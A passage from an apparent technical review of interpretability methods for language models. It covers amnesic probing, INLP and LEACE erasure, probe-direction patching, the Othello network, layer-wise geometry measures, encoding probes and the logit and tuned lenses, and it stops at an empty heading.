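Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed linguistic properties from BERT's activations and measured how well it could still predict words. Their removal method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), comes from Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*. For a yes-or-no property, the whole procedure is as follows:

1. Train a linear probe, with weights w, to predict the property from the activations.
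2. Replace each activation h with h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w. This makes w·h zero for every input, so the probe always gives the same answer.
3. Train a new probe on the altered activations, remove its direction too, and repeat until new probes do no better than guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the altered activations to the rest of the model, without retraining it, and measure the change in the output.
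5. Remove the same number of random directions from the original activations and compare the damage.

INLP needs several rounds because several directions can carry the same property, and even then it removes only what a linear probe can find. Ravfogel and colleagues tested it on word vectors from which a linear classifier could tell stereotypically male words from stereotypically female ones with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy was 49.3%, but a small nonlinear classifier's was still 85.0%.

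In the toy layer (s, 3c), one round removes either variable completely. Removing c leaves (s, 0), and the output is the same as before for every input. Removing s leaves (0, 3c), and the output no longer varies with the input.

The random control works badly in such a small layer. Suppose the output is the sign of the first coordinate. Removing a random direction usually mixes some of 3c into that coordinate, and about four times in five the output then depends on c instead of s. Removing one of only two directions changes the layer drastically, whatever that direction represents. The control is informative only if the number of directions removed is small compared with the width of the layer.

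### Results for BERT

Elazar and colleagues first removed properties from BERT's last layer, which has 768 dimensions. The input included the word the model had to predict, and the model's accuracy before any removal was 94%.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
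| Fine part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could identify phrase boundaries far more accurately than guessing, which was right about 59% of the time, yet removing this information did not harm the model's performance. They also found almost no relation between a property's probe accuracy and the effect of removing it (rank correlation of magnitude about 0.09, p = 0.87).

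That correlation uses the raw drop in accuracy, which is misleading for grammatical relations because removing 738 of 768 directions would ruin almost any layer. Subtracting the damage from random removal moves grammatical relations from the largest effect to the fourth largest and raises the rank correlation to about 0.58. Six properties are too few to conclude much about probes in general from either correlation. The phrase boundary result is better evidence because it shows directly that a property can be easy to decode and make no difference to the step that follows.

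A second version of the experiment hid the target word, as in BERT's training. Removing coarse part of speech cut accuracy from 57% to 33%, while random removal cut it only to 55%. The errors were the kind one would expect from losing part of speech. Accuracy on conjunctions fell from 78% to 4% but on nouns only from 43% to 34%, and in some sentences BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" or "of" with "say". In 12,700 places that called for a determiner, a conjunction or punctuation, BERT predicted a noun or verb 3,982 times, up from 200 before the removal. This pattern is much more convincing evidence that BERT uses part of speech than the fall in accuracy alone.

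Elazar and colleagues also gave the damaged model the correct labels as extra inputs and retrained its output step. If INLP had removed only the target property, this should have restored the model's accuracy. It did for coarse part of speech, but for grammatical relations accuracy recovered only to 74%, so INLP had removed other information as well.

### Erasing a property with a smaller edit

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, show how to erase a property from a layer in one step. They prove that no linear probe can beat a constant guess under any convex loss, including cross-entropy, the usual loss for probes, if and only if every class has the same average activation. The "if" part holds because a linear probe's average convex loss on a class is at least its loss on the class's average activation. If all the classes share that average, the probe can do no better than if every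 input had the same activation.

Erasure therefore only has to make the averages equal. Among all maps that consist of a matrix multiplication and a constant shift, LEACE does this with the smallest average squared change to the activations:

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation, and W rescales the layer so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated. P keeps only the directions that correlate with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula then subtracts the result from h. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that LEACE removes at most one direction for a yes-or-no property.

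Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to repeat the part-of-speech experiment on BERT. With 18 tags, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds, and a probe could still predict the tags slightly better than guessing afterward. The choice of method also changed where BERT seemed to use part of speech. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11.

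In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) reran three of the original experiments with the target word visible. The table gives BERT's word accuracy, which was again 94% before any directions were removed. Each random control removed as many directions as the method beside it.

| Property removed | INLP | Random control for INLP | LEACE | Random control for LEACE |
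|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

In two of the three cases, random removal did more damage than INLP, so those INLP results are no evidence that BERT uses the property. LEACE always did more damage than its control, as did mean projection, a simpler method that removes the difference between each class's average and the average of everything else. The results still support the claim that BERT uses grammatical relations, but the loss is about 7 points with LEACE rather than 85.

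Erasing a property from one layer doesn't stop later layers from rebuilding it. When Elazar and colleagues left the word visible and removed coarse part of speech from any one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. Belrose and colleagues therefore erased part of speech at every layer, fitting LEACE at each one to activations already changed by the earlier erasures. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model LLaMA, this raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random erasure left it at 0.69.

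They also tried SAL, an older method with the same guarantee against linear probes. It raised the loss to 3.24 bits, worse than predicting each token from its overall frequency (2.90 bits). Both methods fully erase the linear information, so the extra 1.5 bits must come from damage to something else. The size of a drop in performance therefore depends on the eraser as well as the property.

### Patching along a probe's direction

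Instead of deleting a property, a researcher can change its value. If a linear probe has weights w and bias b, the edit

h′ = h − 2((w·h + b) / ‖w‖²) w

moves the activation to the mirror-image point on the other side of the probe's boundary. In the toy layer, this simply flips whichever variable the probe predicts, so only a probe for s gives an edit that changes the output.

Removal tests necessity, because if performance falls, the model needed something that the edit took away. Patching tests sufficiency, meaning whether changing the activation along this direction is enough to produce the output expected for the new value. A successful patch is usually more specific evidence, because many kinds of damage can make a model worse, but few turn its right answer into one particular wrong answer.

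*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of edit on BERT. The model had to choose a verb for sentences like "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the singular subject calls for "locks" instead of "lock". The researchers edited BERT's representation of the subject's number. They then used separate probes, trained on other data, to score from 0 to 1 how fully the edit had changed that number and how well it had preserved the number of the nearby noun ("keys").

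In the last layer, a patching method called AlterRep scored 1.00 for the change and 0.72 for preservation, while INLP scored 0.33 and 0.78 with the same probes. Before the edit, BERT chose the right verb 98.6% of the time. With AlterRep, it chose the wrong one almost every time at most edit strengths. This is strong evidence that the output step reads the subject's number from the edited direction.

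INLP's low score may be partly due to the test. An English noun is singular or plural, so no sentence corresponds to an activation with grammatical number deleted. The checking probes were not trained on such activations, and Canby and colleagues suggest that this explains why removal did so badly.

Linear patches worked best only in layers 10 to 12. In layers 1 to 9, edits that followed the gradient of a nonlinear probe scored higher overall. But Davies and Khakzar argue in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) that a more powerful method may change the target more completely and also cause more unintended changes, which make a change in the output harder to interpret.

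### Correlated properties

The most serious objection to removal is that it can also remove features that merely correlate with the property. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a linear probe can rely on such features even if the property's own features would give perfect accuracy. Their proof covers probes trained to maximize the margin between the classes. If the correlated features help to separate the examples nearest the boundary, giving them some weight widens the margin. Removing the probe's direction then removes part of those features too.

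To see whether this matters in practice, they built classifiers that could not be using the property. One judged whether a sentence contradicts another. Words like "nobody" and "never" often appear in contradictions, so they trained it only on examples with the same value for negation, which gave it no reason to rely on such words. They then used INLP to remove negation, with probes trained on data where negation and contradiction were correlated. This should not have affected the classifier's accuracy, but accuracy eventually fell to chance at every level of correlation they tried. Someone using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier used negation. Comparing against the removal of random directions doesn't guard against this error, because random directions seldom line up with the features that the task depends on.

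Stopping the removal early caused a different problem. In a separate test on artificial text, a classifier judged whether a sentence contained a number word such as "fifteen", and the property to remove was sentence length. Removing length only partly mixed the features for number words with those for length. In one case, changing a sentence's length then shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, though the original classifier had ignored length.

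Kumar and colleagues blame the probe, but a better eraser can't fully solve the problem. Suppose that s and c in the toy layer agree for 90% of inputs. Applying LEACE to remove c gives

(s − 0.8c, 0).

The first coordinate is now 0.2s when s and c agree and 1.8s when they differ. The model still has no weight on the second coordinate, but its output now depends on c. No method could erase c completely and leave s unchanged, because s predicts c with 90% accuracy.

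The same example shows how much information can remain after linear erasure. The first coordinate takes a different value in each of the four possible cases, so a nonlinear probe can recover c perfectly. A linear probe trained with cross-entropy would give the coordinate zero weight, as the theorem implies, yet checking whether the coordinate is positive predicts c with 90% accuracy. The coordinate's AUROC is 0.81. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes more generally that a linear score can still be useful for ranking when the class averages are equal.

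### Backup pathways and unnatural activations

If erasing a property at one layer leaves the output unchanged, that is evidence only that the model can produce the same output without the information there. The same information may be available at another token's position, or a later component may compensate when an earlier one stops working. Erasing the property at every layer deals with some of these cases but makes it harder to tell where the model uses it.

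Patching has the opposite weakness, since it can produce activations that the model never would. Suppose the toy layer has a third coordinate d that is always 0, and the output is the sign of s + 5d. Because d is always 0, training never changes a probe's weight on d from its random starting value. A probe for c might then have the direction (0, 1, 0.3). Moving the second coordinate from 3 to −3 along this direction also moves d from 0 to −1.8. The output becomes the sign of s − 9, which is always negative. The model appears to use c, but the output changed only because the patch made d nonzero, which never happens in normal operation.

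Copying part of an activation from another real input, as researchers do in causal abstraction, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the combined activation may still be one that no input produces.

### The Othello network

Othello is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues studied a transformer that had learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without being shown a board. They trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes did poorly and nonlinear ones did well, which suggested that the network stored the board in a nonlinear format.

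A flexible probe might have computed the board state itself, so its accuracy was weak evidence that the network represented the board. The team therefore edited the network's activations until the nonlinear probe decoded a different board from them. The network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the edited board.

In 2023, Neel Nanda relabeled the squares as empty, "mine" or "yours", where "mine" means the disc belongs to the player about to move. Linear probes worked with these labels, and so did linear edits. Pushing an activation along the direction from "mine" to "yours" for one square changed the predicted moves accordingly.

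The toy layer shows why the choice of labels mattered so much. Let m be +1 for a disc belonging to the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc's colour, with black as +1 and white as −1, is then m × t. A linear probe can recover m but not this product, just as it can recover s and c but not s × c. A probe trained only on black's turns would succeed, because colour equals m on those turns. On white's turns it would need the opposite direction, so the two cancel out when it is trained on both. The network can find legal moves without representing which colour each player has, because the rules of Othello are the same for both players.

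The first round of edits succeeded even though the network represented discs as "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white. When it is black's turn, changing a disc from black to white is the same as changing it from "mine" to "yours", so those edits couldn't distinguish the two descriptions. A successful intervention shows that something in the activation controls the output, but the researcher's description of it may not be the best one. A linear probe may also fail only because the researcher chose the wrong labels.

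### Experiments from 2026

Interventions can also test which parts of a layer's geometry matter. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, studied Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B with 144 questions of the form "four months from May is". To change an answer, they added the difference between two average activations, such as those for May and June. Adding it at the starting month's token worked in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, while adding it at the last token, where the model produces its answer, worked in the last third.

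They then separated an activation's direction from its length. Changing only the direction at the last token still changed the answer in the late layers, while changing only the length didn't change it in any layer. Measurements on ordinary text were consistent with this. Across different tokens in the late layers, activations separated by a smaller angle gave more similar predictions, but ordinary distance had no stable relation to how similar the predictions were. Scores based on distance combine length and direction, so they may partly reflect something that doesn't affect which word the model picks.

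The result for length is less surprising than it looks, because these models rescale the final activation to a standard length before computing their output. Even without that step, lengthening the activation would multiply all the word scores by the same factor and leave their order unchanged. The result for direction is more informative, though it comes from a single task.

Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, trained probes to predict whether three models would answer questions about images correctly, then switched off neurons that a probe had selected. On questions about whether an object is in a picture, the best single-layer probe had an AUROC of 0.96 for LLaVA-1.5, 0.97 for Qwen2-VL and 0.74 for PaliGemma.

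Switching off the five neurons with the most influence on LLaVA's probe lowered the model's accuracy from 54.5% to 52.5% overall, and from 100% to 91.7% on object-identification questions. Switching off five random neurons made no difference. In the other two models, switching off the top ten neurons lowered PaliGemma's accuracy by 0.7 points and did not lower Qwen2-VL's, although Qwen2-VL had the most accurate probe. Mann and colleagues conclude that LLaVA concentrates this information in a few late-layer neurons and that the other two models spread it widely.

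That may be right, but the evidence is weak. LLaVA answered only four fewer of the 200 questions correctly overall. Qwen2-VL scored only 55% before the experiment and rose to 60% when the team bypassed a whole component of the layer, so this test could hardly have detected damage. Probing for correctness is also a problem, because the probe may pick up signs that a question is easy, and a model could lose those signs and answer just as well. The ablation doesn't show whether Qwen2-VL has backups for the selected neurons or never needed them.

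### Harding's criteria for a representation

In 2023, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions for saying that part of a language model represents a property. The activations must carry information about the property, and the model must use that information to perform its task. The activations must also be able to misrepresent the property, so that the model acts as if an input had it when the input does not.

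Probing tests the first condition, removal tests the second, and patching can test the third. If a researcher patches the activation for "the boy" so that it encodes "plural", and BERT then chooses the plural verb "lock", the model is treating a singular subject as plural. The third condition matters because damage alone could change the output, whereas a mistake that matches the patch suggests that the activation stands for something.

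In the toy layer, s meets all three conditions and c meets only the first. Phrase boundaries in BERT's last layer also seem to meet only the first, at least for predicting words. There is good evidence that the board in the Othello network meets the first and third, and the edits are strong evidence that the network uses the board when choosing moves. The second condition is the hardest to test because it requires removing one property and nothing else. No such edit exists when s and c agree 90% of the time, so a better test would use inputs chosen so that the two vary independently.

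## Measurements of trained models layer by layer

An intervention tests a claim about one place in a network. To find such places, researchers often measure every layer of a trained model and look for layers where the measurements change. If the results from probes and probe-free measures change at the same depth, the change is less likely to be an artifact of one method. The two kinds of measurement sometimes agree, but less reliably than the strong correlations in some papers suggest.

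### Two early methods

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, recovered syntax trees from BERT without training anything. For every pair of words i and j in a sentence, they did the following:

1. Hide word i and record BERT's vector at that position.
2. Hide word j as well and record the vector at position i again.
3. Take the distance between the two vectors as the impact of word j on word i.

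For a ten-word sentence, the method runs the model 55 times, 10 times with one word hidden and 45 times with two. These runs produce a table of each word's impact on every other word, measured by how far hiding the first shifts the vector for the second. In a sentence about "social media transitions on Capitol Hill", hiding "media" shifts the vector for "transitions" far more than hiding "on" does, although both words are right next to it. A standard parsing algorithm then picks the tree with the greatest total impact among trees whose branches don't cross.

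Wu and colleagues compared the trees with two collections of sentences that linguists' conventions had already turned into trees. These are the percentages of words attached to the correct parent:

| Method | Short newspaper sentences | PUD treebank |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, distance between vectors | 58.6 | 41.7 |
| BERT, change in the probability of the hidden word | 52.7 | 34.1 |
| Untrained BERT, distance between vectors | 16.9 | 10.2 |
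| Attach every word to the next one | 49.5 | 35.0 |

Untrained BERT does far worse, so training matters. But trained BERT is only 7 to 9 points ahead of a rule that ignores the words, and Wu and colleagues conclude that it mostly learned simple, local relations. Some of the errors are only differences of convention. In "on Sunday", the treebank treats "Sunday" as the head of the phrase, while BERT's tree treats "on" as the head, as another school of grammar does. If the direction of each link is ignored, BERT's lead on the PUD treebank grows to about 12 points (52.1% against 39.9%). On the structure of whole documents, however, BERT's trees scored about 34%, below the 41.5% scored by a rule that attaches each unit to the one before it.

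The trees were hardly more useful in practice than simpler information. A classifier that judged opinions in restaurant reviews was 81.2% accurate with these trees, 81.0% with trees from an ordinary parser, and 81.1% with only the distance between words.

Because the method changes the input, it shows that BERT's vector for one word depends on another word. It doesn't show that BERT builds a tree, since the parsing algorithm would return a tree from any table of numbers. The second row of the table is another reason for caution, because the probability of the hidden word gives worse trees than the distance between vectors, even though the probability is closer to what BERT was trained to produce. The method also uses BERT's output, so these results don't show in which layer the dependence arises.

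*DIRECTPROBE* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) compared layers. Its method starts with every labelled example as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters with the same label. A cluster includes all the space between its points, and the method rejects a merger if the new cluster would overlap one with a different label. When no more mergers are possible, a researcher can count the clusters and measure the gaps between them.

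In the toy layer (s, 3c), this procedure finds two clusters for s, which are 2 apart, and two for c, which are 6 apart. For the product of s and c it finds three clusters, because joining the points on both diagonals would make the clusters cross. If there are more clusters than labels, no linear classifier can fit the training data perfectly.

The cluster count is extremely sensitive, though. With 17 parts of speech, four of five language models gave 17 clusters, while RoBERTa-large gave 1,487. Yet a linear classifier on RoBERTa-large fitted all but about five of the 16,860 training words (99.97%). Having one cluster per label doesn't guarantee accurate predictions either. When the task was to label a preposition's role, all five models gave 46 clusters for 46 labels, but the best classifiers were only 72% to 80% accurate on new examples.

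The gaps were more informative. Across BERT's 12 layers, the smallest gap between clusters with different labels and the accuracy of the best classifier both rose and then fell, on all five tasks. Training BERT further on a task increased both in its last layer:

| Task | Smallest gap, before → after | Best classifier's accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Role of a preposition | 0.78 → 4.23 | 77.5% → 81.6% |
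| Function of a preposition | 0.33 → 2.69 | 86.1% → 88.4% |
| Part of speech | 0.30 → 0.77 | 93.6% → 96.0% |
| Relation between two nouns | 0.42 → 4.73 | 86.9% → 90.0% |
| Grammatical relation | 0.35 → 1.08 | 91.5% → 94.8% |

Gaps are comparable only within a task. Before the extra training, for example, the preposition-role task had the largest gap but the lowest accuracy. Even within a task, part of the increase may only be a change of scale, because doubling every activation would double the gaps without making the labels easier to predict.

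The gaps also predicted which labels a classifier would confuse. For relations between nouns, Zhou and Srikumar classified 20 of the 45 label pairs as close together, and those pairs accounted for 93% of the errors.

This agreement with probes is not very surprising, because DirectProbe also needs labels and measures each gap by training a linear classifier to separate two clusters and doubling its margin. Zhou and Srikumar wanted to avoid classifiers partly because their accuracy can depend on the random seed. In their experiments, accuracy varied by up to 7.9 points for a network with two hidden layers, but never by more than 0.7 points for logistic regression, the usual linear probe.

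### Middle layers against the last

Measures that need no labels are a stronger test of agreement. Skean and colleagues applied seven of them to each layer of several language models and compared the results with how useful each layer was on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB). The models included the transformers BERT, Pythia and Llama 3, as well as Mamba, which has a recurrent design.

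On nearly every task, some middle layer beat the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often about halfway through the model.

Four of the measures describe the spread or path of the activations: entropy within a text, entropy across texts, effective rank and curvature. The others test whether a layer produces similar vectors for two damaged copies of the same text. Skean and colleagues made the copies by splitting words, changing random characters and adding typing errors, so that "quick brown" might become "quDUk b rown".

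Let aᵢ and bᵢ be a layer's vectors for the two copies of text i, scaled to unit length. In its usual form, infoNCE is the loss from trying to pick out bᵢ among all N second copies by its similarity to aᵢ:

infoNCE = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [exp(aᵢ·bᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(aᵢ·bⱼ/τ)]

The constant τ controls how sharply the score favours the most similar copy. A layer that makes all texts look alike scores log N, about 6.9 for 1,000 texts, and a layer that makes the copies easy to match scores close to 0.

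DiME, short for difference of matrix-based entropies, compares whole patterns of similarity. Let A and B be the Gram matrices of the first and second copies, and let A∘B be their entry-by-entry product. With S as the matrix entropy,

DiME = average of S(A∘B′) − S(A∘B),

where B′ is B with the texts in a random order. If the layer ignores the damage, texts that are similar in A are also similar in B, so the true pairing keeps more structure and has lower entropy than a random one. A high DiME therefore indicates that the layer recognises the same text despite the damage. A third measure of this kind, LiDAR, checks whether copies of one text form a tight cluster compared with the distances between texts.

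All the measures were strongly related to average task performance across the layers of Pythia-410M. DiME had the strongest relationship, with curvature and infoNCE also near the top. LiDAR and entropy across texts had the strongest relationships in BERT.

These relationships are hard to interpret. Skean and colleagues ranked the measures by distance correlation, which runs from 0 to 1 and doesn't show whether a relationship is positive or negative. Their signed correlations for Pythia were negative for every measure except infoNCE. Layers with higher DiME therefore tended to do worse, although high DiME is supposed to indicate a robust representation. Better layers also tended to have lower entropy, although the paper's theory links higher entropy to more robust representations. If the infoNCE values are losses, as in the paper's definition, better layers tended to have higher losses, which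 is also the opposite of what the theory suggests.

Each correlation is also computed across the layers of only one model. Neighbouring layers are similar because each one adds to the same residual stream, so the layers are far from independent data points. Two curves that both bend around the middle of a network will correlate strongly, even if the bends have different causes.

The MTEB benchmark itself uses probes. Ten of the 32 tasks are classification tasks, for which MTEB trains a logistic regression on the frozen vectors, and this is a linear probe. Most of the other tasks use the similarity between vectors to group, rank or compare texts. One large, irrelevant direction can ruin those similarities while barely affecting a linear probe. A middle layer's better average may therefore reflect a geometry better suited to similarity comparisons as well as more decodable information.

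The advantage of middle layers isn't universal. Alain and Bengio's probes on image classifiers improved almost steadily up to the last layer, and Skean and colleagues found the same in four image transformers. The exception was AIM, which learns to predict the next patch of an image as a language model predicts the next word. Its entropy dipped in the middle layers, as Pythia's did, and its accuracy peaked there. Skean and colleagues conclude that sequential prediction causes the pattern. It may well cause the dip, but it can't fully explain why the middle layers perform better, because Skean and colleagues report the same advantage in BERT. BERT uses the words on both sides of a gap, and its entropy stays high throughout.

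### Choosing a layer without labels

If these measures track usefulness, they should help to choose a layer for a new task. Wang and colleagues tested this on hallucination detection, which means telling whether a language model's answer is factually wrong. They trained a small multilayer probe to predict whether each answer was correct from the activation at its last token. The best layer was always one of the middle layers, in line with Skean and colleagues, but which one varied with the model and the dataset.

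The table gives the probe's AUROC, averaged over five question-answering datasets, when different rules choose the layer:

| Rule for choosing the layer | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest RankMe (a version of effective rank) | 0.686 | 0.739 |
| Lowest curvature | 0.697 | 0.847 |
| Highest intrinsic dimension | 0.684 | 0.807 |
| First effective peak of intrinsic dimension | 0.725 | 0.853 |
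| Lowest validation loss of a trained probe | 0.725 | 0.846 |

Curvature worked almost as well as any rule on Mistral but not on Llama. RankMe did poorly on both. Wang and colleagues chose the layer with the highest RankMe because earlier work had linked high rank to good linear probes, but the negative correlations for Pythia would have been a reason to choose a low rank. Even a measure with a strong correlation across all the layers can be a bad guide to the best one, because the choice depends only on where the peak is.

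The fourth rule is Wang and colleagues' own. They noticed that intrinsic dimension often peaks in the middle layers and again, usually higher, near the output. They suspect that the first peak reflects abstract meaning and the second the return of surface detail as the model prepares to produce a word. Their rule takes the first peak, unless the dimension then climbs steadily and exceeds that peak seven layers later. Using this rule instead of the highest intrinsic dimension raised Llama's AUROC from 0.693 to 0.781 on questions from the HotpotQA dataset.

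The new rule is the best of the label-free ones, but on question answering it does only about as well as the validation loss of a trained probe. On Llama 3.2 1B it did slightly worse, 0.706 against 0.711. Its advantage was clearer in detecting faulty summaries, with 0.771 against 0.712 on Mistral. Wang and colleagues designed the rule after looking at curves from these model families, so a test on unrelated language models would be more convincing.

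Avoiding probes also has little practical benefit here. Training and checking a probe at all 32 layers of Llama took about 30 seconds, while estimating intrinsic dimension took about 10. Detecting hallucinations this way requires labels in any case, to train the final probe.

The choice of token mattered more than the choice of layer for Llama. Llama tended to keep writing after answering, sometimes repeating or contradicting itself. When Wang and colleagues took the activation at the end of the first sentence instead, the AUROC with their rule rose from 0.725 to 0.875. The AUROC for Mistral, which usually stopped after one sentence, rose only from 0.853 to 0.869.

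Switching tokens improved the probes a great deal but hardly changed intrinsic dimension. The activations of correct and incorrect answers became easier to separate without becoming more or less complex overall. A measure that doesn't use labels can't detect such a change if the overall shape stays the same.

### When one direction dominates

Different measures of dimension can also give opposite results at the same depth. Chakraborty and colleagues measured effective rank and participation ratio across the layers of eight language models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. In the middle layers of all eight, both measures fell to their lowest possible values, meaning that nearly all the variance lay in a single direction. Both rose again near the output, and in the Qwen models they were also high in the early layers. But Wang and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension peaked in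 the middle layers of closely related versions of Llama and Mistral.

Both findings can be right. Suppose that 99 of every 100 token activations have length 1 and spread evenly over 1,000 directions, while the hundredth always has length 100 and points in the same direction. That one token produces 99% of the variance, so the participation ratio is about 1.02 and the effective rank about 1.13. An estimate of intrinsic dimension would still be high, because it depends on each point's nearest neighbours, and the neighbours of an ordinary token are other ordinary tokens.

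Something like this probably happens in real models. Transformers of this kind often give the first token of a text an enormous activation in the middle layers. Chakraborty and colleagues pooled the activations of many tokens from each text, whereas Wang and colleagues used one late token from each answer, which would leave out the first token. Chakraborty and colleagues checked whether a few large coordinates determined their results, but they did this in the last layer, their usual setting, where the largest coordinate had only about 9% of the variance on average.

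The same effect might explain part of the dip in Pythia's entropy. Skean and colleagues interpret the dip as a sign that the middle layers filter out noise. They also found that the outputs of a layer's separate components were only mildly compressed, and that the sharp drop appeared once the model added those outputs back to the residual stream. We would expect this if a few huge vectors stay in the stream from layer to layer. Measuring the entropy again without the first token would help decide between the explanations.

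A layer can have low effective rank without having lost information. Wang and colleagues' probes worked best in the middle layers, where related models have almost all their variance in one direction. A probe can still use information in the other directions.

### From layers to whole models

Chakraborty and colleagues' main aim was to compare models, not layers. Their method, latent performance profiling, reduces each model to three numbers that they compute from 100 ordinary prompts:

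- The lowest average uncertainty about the next token, over prompts cut to lengths between 20 and 150 tokens.
- The highest effective rank of the last layer over the same lengths.
- The highest participation ratio of the last layer over the same lengths.

Models with similar benchmark scores can have quite different profiles. Qwen 3B and Mistral 7B scored about equally on a set of hard reasoning tasks, but Qwen's last layer had a much lower effective rank and participation ratio. Chakraborty and colleagues take this as evidence that the two models reach their answers by different internal strategies. Both measures describe only the geometry of the representations, so showing a difference in strategy would require an intervention.

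The nine correlations between the three numbers and three benchmarks were all negative, ranging from −0.75 to −0.32. Only one was statistically significant (p = 0.03), with no correction for testing nine. Model size explains much of the pattern, since larger models were less uncertain. Uncertainty also had a rank correlation of −0.80 with accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but the correlation weakened to −0.29 after the researchers controlled for model size.

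One relationship remained after adjusting for model size. Models with a lower participation ratio were better at continuing sequences such as DYDYDY, and the adjusted rank correlation was −0.90. However, this result comes from eight models, five of them from the Qwen family, and from a task that Chakraborty and colleagues designed with the measure in mind.

The profiles also depend on details of the procedure. The ranking of models by participation ratio with only 10 prompts was almost uncorrelated with the ranking from 1,000 prompts (correlation 0.05), although 100 prompts were enough. Taking the lowest effective rank over the prompt lengths, instead of the highest, partly reversed the order of the models. The correlation between uncertainty and a test of ambiguous words ranged from −0.44 to −0.87, depending on the prompt lengths. Profiles are therefore useful for comparing models only if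 the procedure is the same for all of them.

### Predicting activations from named features

Lampinen and colleagues measured how much of a layer's variance a feature explained by predicting the activations from the feature. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, do this with several sets of named features at once, using what they call an encoding probe. It is a ridge regression from the features to the activations, and its score is the unexplained variance:

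UV = (squared error of the prediction) / (total variance of the activations)

They then leave out one set of features, retrain the regression and measure how much UV rises. The increase is the share of the layer that only those features explain.

In the toy layer, s and c together explain all the variance, so UV is 0. Leaving out c raises it to 0.9, and leaving out s raises it to 0.1. These increases put the two variables on a common scale, which probe accuracy can't do. If s and c agree for 90% of inputs, the increases drop to 0.32 and 0.04, because variance that both variables can explain isn't counted in either increase.

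Shen and colleagues applied the method to BERT and to three versions of wav2vec2, a 12-layer speech model. In the basic version, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. With the encoding probe, however, leaving out the speaker's identity raised UV less at every layer than leaving out features of the speech sounds, so the speaker's identity accounted for less of each layer.

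The contrast was even sharper in the version that Shen and colleagues trained to identify speakers. Leaving out the features for speech sounds made almost no difference to UV from about layer 7 onward, while leaving out the speaker raised it nearly to 1. Although these upper layers were organised almost entirely around the speaker, an ordinary probe could still decode speech sounds from them better than chance.

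In BERT, leaving out either word information or syntax raised UV, and leaving out word information raised it more at every layer. Shen and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes syntax beyond what the words alone explain. That is plausible, but their syntactic features include each word's position in the sentence and the sentence's length, which BERT could encode without encoding any grammar. Their word features are also fixed vectors from another model. If those vectors miss something about a word that its part of speech predicts, the analysis would attribute that information to syntax.

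The comparison depends on the choice of features, because a set with more numbers, or more detailed ones, has a better chance of explaining variance. For example, the probabilities of all possible speech sounds explained more than the single most likely sound. Like CKA, the encoding probe gives more weight to directions with high variance, so it can't show which features the model uses. But unlike an ordinary probe, it shows how much of a layer a linear prediction from the researcher's features fails to explain.

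## Case studies of methods that read words out of activations

Encoding probes, like ordinary probes, can only find features that a researcher has listed in advance. But a language model already contains a map from activations to words, because its last step turns the final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. A lens applies some version of this step to a middle layer and returns a ranked list of words.

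### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A model's last step multiplies the final activation by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row per token. In 2020 a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist tried the same matrix on earlier layers. This is the logit lens, and it fits nothing:

scores = W_U h

Suppose the toy layer (s, 3c) feeds an output step with two tokens, "plus" and "minus", whose rows in W_U are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The logit lens gives them scores of s and −s. If s = 1, "plus" gets a probability of 0.88 whether c is +1 or −1. So the lens shows s, which the model uses, but not c.

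The logit lens is correct here only because the output step directly follows the toy layer. If another layer swapped the two coordinates before the output step, the final activation would be (3c, s). The output would then depend on c, but the logit lens would still show s at the earlier layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls this mismatch of formats the logit lens's critical limitation.

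The tuned lens corrects for the mismatch with a matrix A and a shift b for each layer:

scores = W_U(Ah + b)

Training adjusts A and b to match the lens's probabilities as closely as possible to the model's final prediction, so it needs text but no labels. In the example, training would make A swap the coordinates back. But the lens learns to use anything in the activation that helps predict the model's final prediction, whether or not the model uses it.

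### The Jacobian lens

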